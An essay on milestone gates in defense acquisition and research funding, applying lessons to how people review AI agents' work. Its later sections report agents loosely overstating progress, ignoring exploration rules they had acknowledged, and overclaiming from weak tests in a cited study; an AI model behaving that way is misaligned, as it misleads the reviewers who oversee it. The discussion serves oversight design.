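Some of the evidence about parts was sound. The Italian frigate provided evidence from a real ship, but the Navy was going to build a different one. OCX met nearly all its key requirements, but the faults that ended it were largely outside those requirements.

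Independent reviewers help less than one might expect, as the FCS panel showed, but they are more useful when the dispute is about facts. On an Army short-range missile program, officials reassessed every critical technology themselves and found some less mature than the contractors had reported. They suspected the contractors had interpreted the definitions less strictly.

GAO attributes much of the pressure to approve programs to DOD's budget process, which requires long-term funding commitments before anyone fully understands what a program will need. This gives officials a reason to award large contracts and spend quickly, because the money might otherwise go to another program. They also want to keep suppliers in business.

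### Programs that waited or started again

No program in these records was held at a major gate for immaturity, restructured, and then finished with clearly better results. In some smaller cases, waiting seems to have helped.

Tests of a Navy pod that carries an infrared sensor on F/A-18 fighters showed poor reliability. The program worked on the problem and moved to full production in June 2025, five months late. According to the program office, pods in deployed units by then exceeded the required 40 hours between serious failures. However, independent testers had judged the pod neither effective nor suitable, and production problems have delayed deliveries by about two years. The Army postponed full production of its Precision Strike Missile by six months after failures in operational testing. Officials say that they have overcome the failures and that the missile has since performed well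 in combat. Both products were nearly finished, so a short delay gave engineers time to fix specific faults, whereas Future Combat Systems (FCS) needed years of research.

The Navy's Medium Landing Ship is a better match for the four failures. After years of delays and concerns about cost, the Navy reduced the ship's requirements in December 2024. It asked the Marine Corps and the fleet what they could do without, chose an existing commercial design for the first ships, and postponed the fully capable version. If this works, it would be a good example of a program that improved by reducing its requirements. But construction had not begun when GAO assessed the program, so it is too early to judge, as is Sentinel's restructuring.

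Waiting for a design to mature also has drawbacks. The Air Force approved production of its T-7 training jet in April 2026, although most developmental testing will continue until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The Air Force argues that waiting would mean continuing to fly a 60-year-old trainer, and it plans to check the results before ordering each further batch. Because testing is unfinished, it is not yet clear whether the approval was a sensible risk or the start of another costly failure.

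### What four failures can teach

Cases chosen because they failed can show how an immature program passes a gate, but not how often such programs fail. Suppose 100 programs pass a gate, 50 of them immature, and only ten fail, all of them immature. A study of the ten failures would find immaturity every time, even though 40 of the 50 immature programs succeeded. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real ones can't be estimated from the four programs.

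The cases also depend on GAO's judgment. GAO finds that most programs fall short of its recommended practices, so its advance criticism of these four is weak evidence that its warnings predict which programs will fail.

Hindsight is less of a problem for FCS because GAO discussed the program's weaknesses with Army and DOD officials in early April 2003, more than a month before the approval. GAO also suggested three less risky ways to proceed, including approving the overall design but letting each system enter development only when it was ready. The officials had the relevant evidence and approved the program anyway, so a better report at the review would probably not have changed the decision.

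### Which causes could recur with agents

All four causes could arise when a person reviews an agent's work. The reviewer could mistake a forecast for a result, for example by accepting the bicycle company's loader because the agent reports that it will handle station outages when it builds the charts. Agents also rate their own progress, as the missile contractors did, and may use a word like "complete" more loosely than the reviewer would. The reviewer should check the work itself against the definition instead of checking whether the report uses the word.

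Waivers could cause the same trouble as they did with OCX. Suppose the company accepts a loader that can't handle outages, and an employee corrects the trip records by hand before each test so that other work can continue. The assembled tool then passes the fifth gate because the employee is doing work the tool should do. The reviewer at that gate should remove every temporary workaround and run the test again.

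Reviewers can also have reasons to approve an AI agent's work. A manager who has promised the tool by Friday feels some of the same pressure to keep the project moving that the Army did. A department whose AI budget expires at the end of the year may spend it on a doubtful project rather than lose it.

Other pressures are specific to defense. A company that stops an agent doesn't have to find $2 billion of work for a shipyard, and it has no reason to order six copies of a tool before finishing the design. It also rarely has to choose between an immature replacement and 60-year-old equipment. It therefore has less reason to start an agent's next stage before the evidence is in.

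The largest practical difference is how much it costs to test the parts together early. The Army could not cheaply build rough versions of 18 systems to see whether they worked together. The bicycle company could ask its agent on Monday for a crude version of the whole tool, run it on a week of records that includes an outage, and look at the charts before approving any of the parts. The test would reveal the error only if the crude loader already filled the gaps with zeros, so the company would need to repeat it as the parts changed.

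## Research funding and research agents: work whose milestones cannot be fixed in advance

The bicycle company can ask for a crude version of its tool on Monday because it knows what the finished tool has to do. Researchers often start without that knowledge. Their next useful step depends on what they learned from the last one, so a list of deliverables written on the first day can be out of date by the third.

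Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent several days to study the personas that a language model can adopt. The agent planned to show that training a trait into a model also changes behavior outside the training. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim. If the plan had required the agent to rank, by the third day, which traits change other behavior most, it could have met that milestone only by ranking noise.

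A null result like this can be a success because it tells others which idea not to pursue. But a reviewer who checks for the promised ranking sees only a missed milestone. Fixed deliverables also affect which questions researchers choose, because the safest result to promise in advance is one that is almost certain.

### Why early failure can be a good sign

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) puts this argument into a model. In each of two periods, a worker tries either a known method, which succeeds with probability *p*, or a new one whose success rate is unknown. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but one success with it is evidence that it is better than the known method.

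Let *q* be the chance that the new method works the first time, and *r* the chance that it works again after one success. A worker who tries it and goes back to the known method after a failure can expect *q* + *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p* successes, compared with 2*p* from using the known method twice. Trying the new method is therefore worthwhile when

*q* ≥ *p*/(1 + *r* − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the new method is worth trying when *q* is at least 0.38. At *q* = 0.4, trying it is the better choice, but it fails in the first period six times out of ten, so a reviewer who judges that period by its result will usually see a failure. In longer projects, methods with a lower *q* are worth trying. If the work had ten periods and the worker settled on a method after the first, a *q* of about 0.14 would be enough.

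Manso then adds an employer who wants the worker to try the new method instead of repeating the known one or doing nothing. The best pay scheme tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. A worker who fails and then succeeds can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

The model separates two effects of a gate, the feedback it gives the worker and the threat of ending the work. Timely feedback is essential for exploration because it shows the worker which attempts to abandon. The threat of termination can help by discouraging idleness or do harm by pushing the worker back to the known method.

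### A lemonade stand with a review halfway

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory study of 379 people, 293 of them in the five main groups. Each person ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, color, sugar content and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said that the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location but needed a very different recipe.

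The groups differed only in how the researchers paid them, in a currency called francs.

| Pay | People | Periods 1–10 spent away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
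| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People who earned nothing for the first half still spent 31 seconds on each decision, about as long as those paid for profits throughout. People on a fixed wage spent 24 seconds.

The fourth group is the closest to a project with a gate in the middle. The review ended the game for only 13 of its 71 members, but the prospect of it made the whole group more cautious. People could reach the 800-franc threshold with the old manager's recipe, so the threshold encouraged them to keep using it. This could help explain why Sethi and Iqbal found that strict gates hurt novel products.

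The last two figures in the right-hand column leave out people whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at period 10, the threat of termination still reduced the share at the school, but the benefit of the 250-franc payment was no longer statistically clear. The researchers had also put the best location away from the starting point, so there was always something better to find by exploring. In a field with nothing to find, the same pay scheme would mostly fund failures. The AEA RCT Registry, which lists economics experiments, includes a planned replication of the first three pay schemes.

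An AI agent has no wages to worry about, so the effect may not carry over in the same form. But a gate's criteria are part of the agent's instructions. If the company requires a working estimate of demand by Wednesday, and a simple average would satisfy the reviewer, the agent has little reason to try a method that is less certain to work.

### Scientists on long grants and short ones

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it and had strong evidence within four years. The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

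We can learn little about failed gambles from one famous success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells Capecchi's story, then looks for a wider pattern by comparing two kinds of funding. Standard NIH grants typically ran for three years, had defined deliverables, and were hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, usually appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, and funded them for two more years if it did not renew their appointments.

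The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would make its funding look more effective than it is. Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, chosen by similar panels. They asked the institute's administrators what counted in an appointment, used factors such as earlier high-impact papers to estimate each scientist's chance of being appointed, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. After removing scientists with no counterpart in the other group, they had 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. Their preferred estimate compares how each group's output changed over time.

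The appointees published 39% more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work.

The two groups had similar output for about three years and diverged only after four or five. A reviewer who compared results at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit from the longer grant.

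The institute still held scientists to account, but later. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent output predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first. Each scientist submitted a short plan and five papers, out of an average of 29 published in the first five years, then defended the work before a panel. Because of this limit, the panel's reading did not grow with the amount of research.

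The appointees also had more money and did not publish more per dollar. Long funding periods, freedom, detailed feedback and prestige came together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of longer review intervals. According to the blog Nintil, the reported effect is suspiciously large and the approach probably would not work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how far the program could grow. This is a serious limitation for agents, because the institute gave this freedom to people with a record of important independent research.

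### Managers who rewrite the milestones

The United States also has a research funder that does nearly the opposite, the Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology and manages each project closely. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its program directors have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The National Academies also describe the agency changing milestones, budgets and timelines while projects are running.

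An ARPA-E (2024) presentation for new projects describes quarterly feedback based on a written report and a review meeting. Staff give each milestone and the whole project a color rating, and their ratings can differ from the team's own.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study how managers used these powers. Managers changed projects often, especially the timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. They rarely cancelled projects outright. Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reported, around the time of the agency's 2015 budget request, that the agency had ended 18 of its 362 projects. That 5% is not directly comparable with the medical institute's 15.5%, because many of the 362 may still have been running.

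Projects whose budget or timeline managers cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects of about the same final size that were not cut. The managers may have correctly spotted the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the work. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risk at the start. But every project in their data had an active manager, so the data do not show how the projects would have done without one.

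The agency seems to accept that risk. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that its directors tended to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. The agency is lenient when it selects projects and then corrects them frequently.

Both funders allow a project's original plan to change. The medical institute leaves changes to the scientist, while the energy agency lets a manager make them. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the agency's model suits research with a practical mission in a young area of technology. The mission gives the manager a way to judge a change of plan. For example, a manager who wants a cheaper battery can tell whether a new chemistry might still lead to one. Basic-science projects have no practical goal of this kind to check changes against.

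Close management takes far more reviewing. Quarterly meetings add up to 20 reviews in five years, whereas the medical institute held one.

### Agents on open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has the freedom of a long grant. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was the persona question, and the other was how to detect when the data tables a model receives no longer resemble the ones it learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and credit for experiments on rented processors. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

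Both papers were rejected, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them quickly when they failed, and wrote up what was left.

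A weak test can easily lead people to drop a good idea. Suppose a new method beats the old one in 60% of cases. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on 20 cases would detect the improvement only about one time in eight, while a test on 200 cases would detect it nearly four times in five.

The researchers had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they barred the agent from starting to write its paper for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. Agents still committed too early. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never changed direction again, with over 100 hours left.

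The agents also made poor use of criticism. In about 15 rounds, an AI reviewer that saw only the paper never recommended acceptance, and it listed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews did not emphasize fatal faults, such as hand-picked data, over minor ones. The AI reviewer may also have been a poor judge, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

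The paper was a fixed deliverable, so the agents could not report that they had no good answer. After its early attempts failed, the detector agent argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests. The persona question shows why a null result should count as a success only after someone checks that the evidence is strong enough to rule something out.

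The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the team published the reviews, and a run of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software reproduced most of the failures. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

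### What human input added

People intervened three times in the main runs. They worked around a software fault that crashed the agents' sessions, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions changed the research. The persona agent used part of its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. The experts still found both papers hard to read.

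Extra time and a general request for improvement were therefore not enough. The study does not show whether a person could have rescued the work by questioning its direction, because nobody tried. OpenAI found that people stepped in on over half of its researchers' successful longer agent tasks, but this finding does not show which interventions mattered. The most direct positive evidence is the small trial by Sun and colleagues, in which an agent asked the user whether accuracy or recall mattered more, which it could not have worked out from the data.

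A similar opportunity arose when the detector agent dropped its six approaches. An expert shown a one-page list of them on the first day, with the size and source of each test, might have asked for better data on the most promising one.

### Replacing the fixed deliverable

Suppose the bicycle company wants to know whether anyone can estimate demand at a station with missing records. It cannot list the deliverables in advance, but it can control the work in other ways. The table compares four of them. The reviewer times are assumed and exclude reading the final report.

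| Control | Reviewer's work | 40-hour project | 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or compute budget | 15 minutes to set it | 0.25 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Questions to answer by a date | 45 minutes per answer, with one question for every 20 hours of work | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Stopping criteria | An hour to write them, and 30 minutes each time the agent meets one, about every 40 hours | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
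| Review of the next plan | 20 minutes per change of direction, with six in the first 40 hours and one in every 40 hours after that | 2 hours | 3 hours |

Setting a budget takes almost no time, but it only limits the loss. In Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, the agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The company could reserve part of the budget for exploration, or release the second half only after someone has looked at the first results.

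If a milestone is a question to answer by a set date, a negative answer can also meet it. The company might ask the agent to find out by Tuesday whether weather data can fill a one-day gap, and accept "yes", "no" or "inconclusive", supported by evidence. Accepting "inconclusive" would remove the pressure to turn weak results into a firm conclusion. But the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports each answer, and that work grows with the number of questions.

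Stopping criteria are rules for giving up, set before anyone has a stake in the result. The company could require the agent to run at least 200 test cases before abandoning an approach, and end the project if three approaches tested this way all fail to beat a simple average. Software can count the cases, so the reviewer needs to look only when the agent reaches a limit. Good criteria are hard to write, though. The 800-franc threshold at the lemonade stand was also a stopping criterion, and it discouraged the exploration that the game rewarded.

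In a next-plan review, the agent pauses when it wants to change direction and reports what it tried, what it ruled out and what it proposes to do next. The number of reviews depends on how often the plan changes, so reviewer time grows more slowly than the project if most changes come early, but would grow as fast as the work if the project kept changing direction. The reviews also come at awkward times, since six reviews in 14 hours would interrupt most of a working day and some of the night. While it waits for a review, the agent could continue with an approved second choice.

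This control depends most on the reviewer's skill. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment were poor at telling sound plans from flawed ones even for everyday tasks, and a research plan is harder to judge. A manager at the bicycle company could check that a test used enough stations but might not know that a better method exists. The original authors had spent months on the same question and could have recognized this, but a company with such an expert has less need for the agent.

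Software should enforce whichever control the company chooses, as Abdo and Brom suggested for their gates. Kirgis and colleagues' agents at first acknowledged the rules on exploration but later ignored them, and a second agent had the power to open the 48-hour gate early.
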